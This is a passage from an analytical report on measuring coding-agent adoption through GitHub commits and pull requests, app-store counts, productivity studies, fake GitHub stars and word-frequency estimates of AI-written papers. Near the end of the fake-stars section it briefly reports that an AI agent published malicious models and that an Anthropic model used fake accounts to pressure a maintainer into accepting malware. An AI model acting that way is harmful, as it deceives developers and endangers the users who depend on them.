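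That is lower than the rate for each of the other eight registries, where the lowest rate is 1.60%, for Maven, the main registry for Java. But the figures for those registries still include their own largest contributors, so it would be just as hasty to conclude that other .NET programmers are unusually slow to use agents.

### GitHub's figure of more than 40%

By GitHub's count, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, which is far higher than any of these shares of commits. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that GitHub counts a pull request if its first draft came from an agent that the company could detect, and regards the result as a minimum. The figure does not measure the share of code written by agents, because a developer may rewrite the agent's draft and the project may reject it.

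GitHub counted 110 million pull requests from agents in September, and that total seems to include private repositories. EconoTimes notes that the activity totals in GitHub's report generally do. Amplifying estimates that 1.9 million pull requests a week carry a Claude Code mark, and it found that these made up 17.5% of public pull requests on one day. Those two figures imply about 11 million public pull requests a week in total, or 47 million a month. A large part of the 110 million must therefore have been in private repositories, even if Amplifying's estimate is off by 30 to 40%, which it warns is possible.

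GitHub can also recognise work by its own Copilot agent from internal records, while outside researchers have only public marks. The closest public figure for the same month is somewhat lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found an agent mark on 32.5% of pull requests in a sample of public ones up to 27 September.

That public figure is unstable, however. By late November it had fallen to 17.8%, based on two batches of about 1,000 recent pull requests. GitHub gets 11 million pull requests a week, so each batch covers roughly a minute of activity. Within about a month, Amplifying's weekly counts also fell from about 13,000 to 170 for Copilot's agent and from 27,000 to nine for Google's Jules. Amplifying calls the Copilot decline real, but a near-total collapse in both counts at once looks more like a fault in detection. Those agents are too small to explain the drop in the overall share, so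 the cause of that drop remains unclear.

The rise from 17% in March to over 40% in September shows that agents became much more common in pull requests, but it may overstate the growth in their total work. GitHub said that activity picked up around June as models improved, agent tools expanded and more agents ran in the cloud, without singling out one cause. An agent in the cloud often delivers its work as a pull request, while one on a developer's computer may commit directly. If developers switched from local agents to cloud agents, the agents' share of pull requests would rise even if they wrote no more code.

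### How 1% and 40% can both be right

The main estimates differ in what they count, where, when and how:

| Unit | Population | Date | What counts as agent use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Fifteen widely used projects | January–June 2026 | Agent as author or AI tool as co-author | Under 1% | RedMonk |
| Commit | 5,682 critical repositories | January–June 2026 | Four kinds of explicit mark | 4.13% | Wider scan |
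| Commit | 315,426 projects with at least one agent commit | March 2026 | Bot account, message signature or name suffix | 6.7% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Pull request | 1 million critical repositories | May 2026 | Agent as co-author | 10% | AI World |
| Pull request | Sample from public GitHub | To 27 September 2026 | Public agent mark | 32.5% | Amplifying |
| Pull request | GitHub, apparently with private repositories | September 2026 | First draft by a detectable agent | Over 40% | GitHub |
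| Project | 128,018 active, established projects | 21 February 2026 | Any file, commit or pull-request mark | 22–29% | Robbes and colleagues |
| Project | Update of the same study | End of May 2026 | Any file, commit or pull-request mark | 32–38% | Robbes and colleagues |

The 6.7% in Khosravani and Mockus's row leaves out every project without an agent commit, so the share across all projects must be lower. AI World (2026) reported that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests, up from 2% in October 2025.

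The choice of unit alone can produce gaps this large. Suppose ten projects each receive 100 commits in one month. Agents open a total of eight pull requests in two of the projects, with five commits in each pull request. People open twelve pull requests across all ten projects and make their remaining commits directly. Agents then make 4% of commits (40 of 1,000), open 40% of pull requests (8 of 20) and are active in 20% of projects (2 of 10). If the two projects squash each of the agents' pull requests into a single commit, the agents' share of commits drops to 0.8% (8 of 968), although they have done the same work.

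The real figures also differ by date and population, so no fixed ratio converts one into another. RedMonk's projects are established and have experienced maintainers, while GitHub's total includes company code and weekend experiments. The figures would contradict one another only if they differed for the same unit in the same repositories over the same period. When the wider scan covered RedMonk's fifteen projects, the results were consistent, with both counts below 1% for the same two marks.

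## More commits, but how much more software?

Commits and pull requests record steps in making software, but most people see only the finished product. In *Where's the Shovelware?*, the programmer Judge (2025) used counts of finished products to challenge claims that AI had transformed programming. Shovelware is low-quality software released in bulk. Judge argued that if AI had made many programmers far more productive, huge numbers of new apps, websites and games should have appeared by September 2025, including 10,000 Tetris clones on the games store Steam.

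Judge was an early enthusiast for AI coding. He began to doubt it after a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. For six weeks he tossed a coin before each of his own tasks to decide whether to use AI. He was slower with it by a median of 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and he estimated that he would need another four months of data to get a clear answer. He then turned to public counts for a much larger sample, charting new apps in Apple's and Google's stores, new games on Steam, domain names and new public repositories on GitHub. The charts were "flat at best", and he concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

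### What the argument needed

The developer Searls (2025) replied five days later, in *I've got your shovelware right here*, that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, just when he thought the tools had become useful. He also argued that a skilled developer could gain a great deal without any boom in the totals. He had just spent about three hours at the computer building a small project that would otherwise have taken him weeks. One project shows that AI can save somebody time, but it isn't enough to estimate the average time saved.

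Another reader noticed that the app-store charts seemed to be a data vendor's stock images, with the real figures behind a paywall. That reader checked another database, Appfigures, and found that the number of new apps per month had been rising since about March 2025, from around 17,000 to 30,000 in Apple's store and from 20,000 to 35,000 in Google's.

Judge's argument assumes that enough programmers already use the tools, and that the time they save goes into new public products rather than better versions of old products, a company's internal tools or a shorter working day. It also assumes that writing code was what limited the number of releases, and that the counts are recent and accurate enough to show a change. If these assumptions hold, flat counts are good evidence against a doubling of productivity across the profession, the kind of claim Judge was attacking. They are much weaker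 evidence against a gain of 10 or 20%, which normal year-to-year variation in the counts could hide.

### What happened to the counts

Apple's App Store changed the most. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that the number of new apps a year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* cites a Sensor Tower figure, published in The New York Times, of about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025, but warns that the firm extrapolates from incomplete data. Another firm, Appfigures, estimated that submissions rose by 24% in 2025 to 557,000, according to the forum comment *Maybe the top 15,000 PyPi packages isn't the best way to measure* (2026). The firms disagree about the size of the 2016 peak, but both found that a long slump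 ended in 2025.

The monthly number of "Show HN" posts, in which people present their own projects on the forum Hacker News, rose too. It more than doubled in a year, according to a count by Pete Goldsmith. Santo (2026), who had found Judge's question compelling the previous autumn, cites the count in *The shovelware cometh*.

The published total of domain names includes renewed names and so changes slowly, which makes it more useful to compare yearly net increases. Verisign's *Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026) gave a total of 401.6 million for mid-2026, up 29.9 million in a year. That is more than eight times the increase of 3.5 million that Verisign reported for the year to early 2023, but these totals don't show whether AI contributed to the faster growth.

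The number of games released on Steam fits Judge's view better. GamingOnLinux's *Over 19,000 games have released on Steam in 2025* (2025) listed 14,111 new games in 2023, 18,558 in 2024 and 19,008 in 2025 by early December. Most of the growth came in 2024, before coding agents were widely available. With a few weeks left in 2025, that year's count was only about 2% above the 2024 total.

Judge was probably right that the charts showed no boom up to early 2025, though there are doubts about his app data. He was wrong to judge the tools by that, since the number of new apps rose sharply within months. But the later boom doesn't prove that programmers became more productive. TechSpot (2026) reported that people with little or no coding experience were the main force behind the new apps. An app from a first-time developer is evidence of diffusion, and it adds to the total even if professionals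 work no faster than before.

### Following the same developers over time

Store totals can't separate new developers from faster ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) separated them in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* by following more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted an AI tool. They studied autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision ("sync" agents), and agents that carry out a task alone and hand back the result ("async" agents). They identified GitHub Copilot adopters from Microsoft's confidential usage records, and adopters of other tools from public traces such as a developer's first commit to a CLAUDE.md file.

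They matched each adopter with a developer who had never adopted the tool, had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. The one-year gap matters because many developers who seem not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately, and comparing adopters with them would make the tools look less effective than they are. But anything else that changed developers' activity between the two years can also affect the estimate.

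The researchers measured output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed. These are the estimated increases at each stage of production:

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
| Files changed | 50.8% | 187.0% | 52.4% | 290.2% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
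| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | Not applicable | 30.5% |

The rounded sums are the paper's headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. No single group of developers showed all these gains, because the autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the agent estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025. The release figure also leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. Without autonomous agents, the gain in commits is 145%, still almost five times the gain in releases.

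People often adopt a tool just before a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines. Even if that whole rise came from busy periods, it would explain only about a fifth of the 109% rise for supervised agents.

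The percentages are averages across developers, and the least active ones gained most. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active. This makes the average a poor guide to total output. Suppose one developer goes from two commits a week to four and another goes from 50 to 55. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises only 13%, from 52 to 59.

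Commits from a fixed group of developers may give a rough signal of better models, which GitHub's totals can't. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits shrank and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's newest models, and rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The group stayed the same throughout, so new adopters can't explain the rise. Practice might explain some of it, but practice should improve results gradually.

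### The weak-link explanation

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. Each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Developers check lines of code and assemble them into files, then group the changes into commits, and so on up to a release. If AI multiplies the code but nobody has more time to check it, most of the extra code has to wait.

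How much gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without extra wheels. If the earlier stage's output is multiplied by *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

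[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75. This is what the formula gives for one stage with that θ:

| Earlier stage's output | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | No gain | 43% gain | 68% gain |
| Grows tenfold | No gain | 59% gain | 462% gain |
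| Grows without limit | No gain | 59% gain | Gain without limit |

An elasticity of 0.25 is therefore close to fixed proportions. Some of the gain is lost at every stage. If developers produce twice as many lines of code, the model predicts 43% more files, 25% more commits, 17% more pull requests, 11% more projects and 8% more releases. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9% in the model. Supervised agents raised releases by about 20%, so if the model is right, they must also have helped at later stages. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion because most of the agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests are far larger than the model predicts from code-writing alone.

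They call the model highly stylised and don't claim to have identified the real production process. They fitted two parameters to just five numbers and assumed that both were the same at every stage. A simpler explanation could account for part of the pattern. Developers may put more into each release instead of releasing more often, which a count of releases would miss.

Human review is an obvious candidate for the bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that the extra changes weren't simply bad code, though bad code is reversed only if someone notices it and thinks it worth undoing. The target also gave developers a reason to split their work into more pull requests.

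### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues then counted new products in four marketplaces up to spring 2026 to see whether the extra software reached anybody. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, close to Sensor Tower's average of roughly 93,000 a month for the first half of the year. New apps in Google's store had been falling for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, and recovered to around 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

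For the first three of these, the researchers also totaled the use that each month's new products got in their first three months. They used downloads for Google and Chrome and the number of ratings for Apple, whose downloads they couldn't see. Total use was flat in Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling in Chrome's. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

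The researchers conclude that the new apps were not giving even small groups of users something that suited them better. The figures don't establish this. Although the share of apps that reach ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that reach it still rises if the total grows by more than half, and by April 2026 Apple's total had roughly doubled or more. Some of those apps may be useful to a few hundred people who had nothing suitable before. Three months is also a short time for an app to attract users, and software that companies build for their own staff never appears in a store. The marketplace data rule out a large early surge in the use of new apps, but they can't show whether the extra apps are poor or just hard to find.

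### GitHub's totals do not add up as one series

Further up the production chain the numbers are far larger, and GitHub's own totals for them seem to contradict each other:

| Period | Published figure | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 986 million commits, or pushes | 82 million |
| August 2025 | Nearly 100 million commits | Nearly 100 million |
| Autumn 2025 | Implied by the sixfold rise to 7.4 billion | 1.2 billion |
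| Early April 2026 | 275 million commits a week | 1.2 billion |
| April 2026 | 1.4 billion commits a month | 1.4 billion |
| August 2026 | 2.9 billion commits a month | 2.9 billion |
| October 2026 report | 7.4 billion commits a month | 7.4 billion |

The figures for August 2025 and the 2025 report year come from It's FOSS. The weekly figure comes from a post by Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The figures for April and August 2026 come from Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, and the last figure is the total reported by Tom's Hardware.

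These figures can't all use the same definition, because commits would then have had to jump from under 100 million a month to 1.2 billion within weeks in late 2025. Daigle nevertheless cited "1 billion commits in 2025" alongside the 275 million a week and a projection of 14 billion for 2026, and Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) treated the two counts as a single series.

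The smaller figure may count pushes rather than commits. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text, and the two counts can be very different. In the week described in GitHub's *Still Committing Like Crazy*, early in the site's history, the average push contained 3.5 commits, with daily averages from 2.5 to 5.5.

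*Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, gives a third figure, 5 billion commits in 2025. The total excludes automated activity and adds together what public projects in each economy sent and received. If it counts each contribution twice, once where it was sent from and once where it arrived, there were about 2.5 billion public commits.

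With that assumption, most of the numbers can be reconciled:

1. Suppose the 986 million are pushes to public repositories. At about 2.5 commits each, they contain roughly 2.5 billion public commits, in line with half of WIPO's total.
2. Only 18.5% of contributions on GitHub went to public repositories in 2025. If the same share holds for commits, the total including private ones was about 13 billion for the year, or 1.1 billion a month.
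3. That is close to the 1.2 billion a month that the sixfold rise implies for autumn 2025.

The spring 2026 figures fit as well. Public repositories received about 57.8 million commits a week in March, or 21% of the 275 million that Daigle gave for the whole site a few weeks later. Private repositories can therefore account for nearly all of the gap. This reconstruction relies on a public share taken from another source and a guess about WIPO's method, so it shows only that the figures *could* be consistent. It still makes the fourteenfold rise very doubtful, because public commits would have grown by only about a fifth, from 48 million a week in 2025 to 57.8 million.

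Merged pull requests are a useful check because they don't depend on the difference between a push and a commit. *Ninety Million Pull Requests* (Basil's Workshop, 2026) reports that they rose from an average of 43.2 million a month in the 2025 report year to 90 million a month by spring 2026. They roughly doubled, which is substantial growth but far less than fourteenfold.

The latest part of the series is harder to explain, because commits would have had to rise from 2.9 billion a month to 7.4 billion between August and the October report. Agents that save their work after every small step could produce such a jump, and so could another change of definition. The strain on GitHub's computers shows that much of the growth was real. GitHub blamed a seven-hour outage in August on record traffic, and Tom's Hardware reports that GitHub added 4 million processor cores during the year. Merged pull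 requests rose fourfold over the same year, more slowly than commits but still very fast.

### What a commit now stands for

Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply that a developer who used to make 100 commits for every ten releases makes 245 commits and 13 releases with the combined gains from autocomplete and supervised agents. Each release now takes about 19 commits instead of ten, so a commit accounts for about half as much of a release. Yet a typical commit contains far more code, because with supervised agents, lines of code grew about four times as much as commits did.

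When an autonomous agent makes the commit, the developer's work shifts to describing the task and checking the result, which may leave no record. The number of commits per release also depends on the tool. By the same estimates, it rises from ten to about 12 if the developer uses only autocomplete, and to about 17 with only supervised agents. No fixed correction can convert 2026 commits into their 2021 equivalent, because the mix of tools keeps changing.

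## Fake stars on GitHub

Coding agents raise commit counts even when nobody is trying to inflate them. When star counts are inflated, it is often deliberate. Stars are GitHub's public bookmarks. Any account can add one to a repository with a click, and the repository's page displays the total.

Developers often compare star counts when choosing between packages that do the same job. Researchers use them to select samples. Robbes and colleagues, for example, required at least 10 stars. Investors look at them too. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026) cites figures from the venture capital firm Redpoint, in which the median startup had 2,850 stars at its seed round (an early investment) and 4,980 at the next stage, Series A. Those medians don't show that stars persuaded anyone to invest. hrbrmstr also reports that suspected fakes made up 47.4% of the stars on a project that topped the ROSS Index, a ranking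 of fast-growing open-source startups.

Stars are cheap to buy. In July 2024, *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) listed seven merchants found through Google. Most charged 10 to 70 cents a star, with minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars. An investigation by the website Awesome Agents, reposted by Saxena, later found stars for as little as 6 cents. At 10 cents each, the 2,850 stars of a typical seed-stage startup would cost $285. Other people trade stars in exchange groups, and some companies have offered gifts to anyone who stars their project. He and colleagues count stars obtained in any of these ways as fake.

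### How StarScout finds them

Sellers of fake stars can disguise their accounts, but they have to deliver on time and keep their costs down, so they use either throwaway accounts or the same accounts repeatedly. Hao He and colleagues built StarScout, a tool that searches for both patterns in a public archive of GitHub activity, and ran it on 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024.

An account fits StarScout's "low activity" pattern if it has starred only one repository and taken at most one other action, in that repository on the same day.

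The "lockstep" pattern is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within some 30-day period. Suppose a merchant controls 60 accounts, and 12 customers each order 50 stars for a different repository at different times during the spring. If the merchant fills each order within a few days, the group fits the pattern. Sixty unrelated users would be very unlikely to star so many of the same repositories at about the same times.

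There are too many possible groups among 326 million stars to check them all, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook deployed against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from particular repositories and builds the largest suspicious group it can find around each, but it can miss some groups.

Either pattern can also match innocent people, such as a newcomer who signs up, stars one project and never returns. Merchants' accounts sometimes star famous projects to look normal, so a repository can have fake stars without having bought any. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes exceeded 10% of all-time stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's stars.

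| | Suspected fake stars | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filters | 6.0 million | 26,254 |
| After the filters | 3.81 million | 18,617 |

About 301,000 accounts gave the stars that remained after filtering. The six million stars in the paper's title were counted before filtering, but hrbrmstr attributes them all to the 18,617 repositories that remained afterward. That gives about 322 fake stars per repository, instead of the 205 that the filtered figures give.

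### How well the detections hold up

He and colleagues tested StarScout's recall on a known malware network, because buying stars for the test would have meant paying the merchants. StarScout found 81% of the network's 847 repositories and 76% of its 15,672 accounts.

They could not measure precision directly, so they checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of the filtered repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. The filters clearly helped, since only 70% of repositories and 19% of accounts had disappeared in the unfiltered set.

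Both checks are much more convincing for malware than for ordinary software. GitHub may have deleted a repository because it contained malware or pirated software, regardless of whether its stars were fake. A flagged startup repository that is still online has passed neither check. He et al. note that even 99% precision would leave about 180 repositories wrongly flagged, and they avoid naming any that aren't obviously malicious.

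### Who bought stars

Fake stars became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, 3,499 repositories had suspected fake-star campaigns, which was 16.7% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month. The blog post *how to ruin all of package management* (2025) gives the 16.7% as a share of all "starred repositories", a far larger group. He and colleagues report that fake stars made up a much smaller share of all stars, no more than 1% in any month. Their totals imply an average of 1.2% over the period, so the monthly figure must be slightly too low or use a different base.

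Most of the repositories were probably malware. Their contents disappeared when GitHub deleted them, but their names often referred to pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, like the names of surviving repositories that contained malware. About 84% of the repositories in the filtered set were active for less than ten days.

Only 1,783 of the repositories with suspected campaigns were still online. He and colleagues classified all of those that had reached GitHub's Trending page or belonged to a published package, along with a random sample of the rest. Spam and phishing made up 23% of the repositories they classified, followed by AI projects at 17% and blockchain at 13%. Many of the AI projects were code for academic papers or startup products. Scaling up the sample suggests roughly 270 AI projects, or about 1.5% of all the repositories with suspected campaigns. However, AI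 projects made up 32% of the 78 repositories that reached the Trending page, where developers were most likely to see them.

### Do fake stars attract real ones?

He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars led to real ones. Their statistical model relates a repository's real stars in one month to its real and fake stars in earlier months. It adjusts for lasting differences between repositories and for changes that affected all of them. Converted from the published coefficients, the results are:

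| If this number doubles | Change in real stars this month |
|---|---|
| Real stars last month | +29% |
| Fake stars last month | +5% |
| Fake stars two months ago | +2% |
| All fake stars up to three months ago | −3% |

Fake stars were followed by a small gain in real stars for under two months, and then by a small loss. The fake stars may not have caused the loss. As He and colleagues note, an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that attracts few real users. The early gain is also doubtful, because any star that StarScout didn't flag counts as real. If StarScout misses some of the stars in an order delivered over several weeks, they are counted as real stars that followed the fake ones.

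Shen and Sood (2026) avoid these problems with a randomised experiment in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. In spring 2023, they chose 100 of 622 new Python packages at random to receive stars from people they knew. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 packages in that group. The median package gained 19 stars from acquaintances alone, or 69 if it also received bought stars. Over the next five months, they detected no effect on downloads, code contributions or the number of real stars. They added few stars for ethical reasons, so the experiment can't rule out an effect from the thousands that a commercial campaign might use.

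None of this would deter someone distributing malware, because a repository that exists for a week is gone before fake stars might hurt it.

### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The more recent evidence comes from individual campaigns, so it can't establish whether fake stars have kept growing across the whole site. The largest campaign, which the security company JFrog described on 1 December 2026, advertised fake game cheats through 1,559 GitHub repositories and 3,501 pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), the 1,557 accounts behind the repositories had traded about 340,000 stars among themselves. The accounts were only about two weeks old, yet their stars equal about 9% of StarScout's filtered total for five and a half years. Each account gave more than 200 stars, so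 the low-activity rule would have missed them all, although they fit the lockstep pattern closely.

GitHub had already removed about 500 repositories from an earlier wave. Antipov (2026) reported in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* that Hugging Face had blocked the pages JFrog found, but that nobody had confirmed that the new GitHub repositories had been removed.

AI agents can now run their own accounts. In November 2026 JFrog found an agent that had published malicious models from its own Hugging Face account, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day. This case didn't involve stars, but if agents can create realistic accounts cheaply, a merchant of fake stars could use each one less often and make the lockstep pattern harder to find. About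 15% of the accounts in StarScout's filtered set already looked fairly realistic, with code and repositories of their own.

### When a trace is worth faking

Someone who considers only money has a reason to inflate a count when

expected gain > *N* × *c* + *q* × *L*

where *N* is the number of units they need, *c* is the cost of each, *q* is the chance of being caught and *L* is the resulting loss. For a malware distributor, 200 stars at 10 cents cost $20, and *L* is close to zero because the account is disposable. A founder has a reputation to lose but also much more to gain. Suppose a seed round is worth $100,000 to the founder personally. If there were no risk of being caught, spending $285 on stars would pay off once it raised the chance of getting the round by 0.3 percentage points.

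The gain from fake stars depends on who believes the star count. Shen and Sood explain this with signalling theory from economics, in which a signal is informative if it is hard to produce without the quality it is supposed to indicate. As stars become cheap to fake, experienced developers should give them less weight, which also makes them less worth buying.

AI assistants may be easier to fool. The security firm Island investigated 88 malicious repositories with faked stars, copies and commit histories, then asked ChatGPT to recommend the kind of software one of them offered. Neely (2026), in *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*, reports that ChatGPT listed that repository among its top recommendations. Island couldn't tell whether any of the faked signals had caused the recommendation.

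The same reasoning applies to other traces. A script can download a package thousands of times, and an employer can advertise a job it doesn't plan to fill. People can commit to their own repositories with almost no effort. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), which classifies types of abuse on GitHub, includes scripts that repeatedly make trivial changes to a file so that a project looks active.

A merged pull request in a widely used project is much harder to fake than a star, because a maintainer with a reputation and users to protect has to accept the change. Anyone can open a pull request, and in November 2026 attackers used 4,837 hijacked accounts to open them in 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Each merge requires a new change that is worth accepting, so the thousandth takes about as much work as the first,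 and the code stays public for anyone to inspect. If a contributor spends five hours on an accepted change and values their time at $50 an hour, the change costs $250, as much as 2,500 stars. The project has to be one that other people depend on, because owners can merge anything into their own repositories.

Coding agents make code changes easier to write, which leaves review as the main barrier, but agents can also undermine review. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic's model had used fake accounts to pressure a real GitHub maintainer.

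### Rankings and totals

Fake stars distort rankings much more than totals. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, examined the stars of 15 frameworks for building AI agents up to March 2026. They flagged a star if at least two of three warning signs were present: an account no more than a week old, an empty profile, or an hour in which the repository gained at least 50 stars. These were the three frameworks with the most stars:

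| Framework | All stars | Flagged | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 182,405 | 30,655 | 151,750 |
| Langflow | 146,655 | 40,547 | 106,108 |
| LangChain | About 130,000 | Under 5% | Over 123,000 |

Removing the flagged stars moves Langflow from second place to third but cuts the total for all 15 frameworks (808,042 stars) by only 9 to 12%.

Some flagged stars may be real, since genuine excitement can bring in many new accounts with empty profiles. AutoGPT gained nearly 112,000 stars in April 2023 after demonstrations of it spread on social media. Zhang and colleagues think that Langflow's flagged stars may partly reflect news of its parent company's acquisition. The number of people who have contributed code is harder to inflate than the number of stars, and LangChain leads Langflow by much more on that measure, with 5,362 contributors to 707.

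Fake stars distort the growth of a total only if their share changes. If real stars across GitHub grew by 20% in a year while the fake share rose from 0.2% to 1%, measured growth would be 21%, a small error. Counting the repositories that pass some threshold is much riskier, because buyers can purchase just enough stars to pass it. About 21,000 repositories gained at least 50 stars in July 2024. Excluding those with suspected fake-star campaigns leaves about 17,500, so fake stars could have raised this count of popular projects by as much as 20%.

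## Detecting AI-assisted writing in papers from word frequencies

Scientists who use AI to write a paper seldom leave the kind of explicit mark that coding agents often leave on GitHub. But language models favour certain words, and those words have quickly become more common in papers. Kousha and Thelwall (2025) found in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* that about 3.6% of papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, contained some form of "underscore" in 2022, and about 20% did in 2024. Researchers can use such jumps to estimate how many papers had AI help with their wording, without judging whether any particular paper did.

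### Excess vocabulary

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) adapts a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The paper makes the same comparison for word frequencies in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

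For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they projected the 2024 share from the shares in 2021 and 2022. A word in 4% of abstracts in 2021 and 5% in 2022 would have a projected share of 7% in 2024. If a word had been declining, they projected its 2022 share unchanged, which makes the measured excess smaller. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. The much more common word "potential" exceeded its projection by 5.2 percentage points.

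New research topics also change vocabulary, as when "pandemic" and "lockdown" became more common from 2020. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted the excess words by hand into content words and style words, without seeing which year each came from. Nearly all the excess words of the pandemic years were content words. In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words such as "intricate" and "notably". Before the pandemic, from 2013 to 2019, no word of either kind exceeded its projected frequency by more than one percentage point.

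Any single marker word is missing from many AI-assisted abstracts, so the researchers counted abstracts with at least one word from a group. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 rare style words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common ones. The researchers averaged the two figures and concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

### From an excess to a share of papers

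Suppose a marker word appears in a share *p* of all papers, a share *m* of the AI-assisted ones and a share *q* of the others. The correction that Daniotti and colleagues made for their code classifier's errors, with *m* as the true positive rate and *q* as the false positive rate, then gives the AI-assisted share *a*:

*a* = (*p* − *q*) ÷ (*m* − *q*)

Researchers can project *q* from the years before ChatGPT. They can't observe *m* directly, because they don't know which papers had AI help, but it can't be more than 100%. Therefore

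*a* ≥ (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 10% and *p* is 30%, at least 20 ÷ 90, or 22%, of papers are AI-assisted. Kobak and colleagues used the simple gap *p* − *q*, which gives an even lower figure of 20%. The true share could be far higher than either:

| Share of AI-assisted papers that contain the marker (*m*) | True AI-assisted share (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% |
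| 30% | 100% |

Some earlier researchers estimated *m* by having language models write or revise scientific text and counting the words. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used this approach on 1.1 million papers and preprints and estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science preprints by September 2024. The estimate depends heavily on which models and prompts the researchers choose. Two teams that used this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 18% and 35%. The excess-vocabulary method doesn't require choosing models or prompts, but it gives only a lower bound.

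### Nine in ten biomedical papers

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tried to turn the bound into an estimate. They searched the full texts of 1,194,287 papers in PubMed Central for the same 379 style words. They fitted a straight line to each word group's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025.

With a large group of words, almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them, so *m* is close to 100% and the bound is close to the true share. But if the group is too large, almost every unassisted paper contains one too, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. Holzwarth and colleagues tried groups of different sizes, discarded those with large standard errors and used the one with the highest bound. On simulated papers, their estimates were within two percentage points of the true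 share. However, the simulation supplied the correct *q*, so it tested the choice of words but not the projection from past years.

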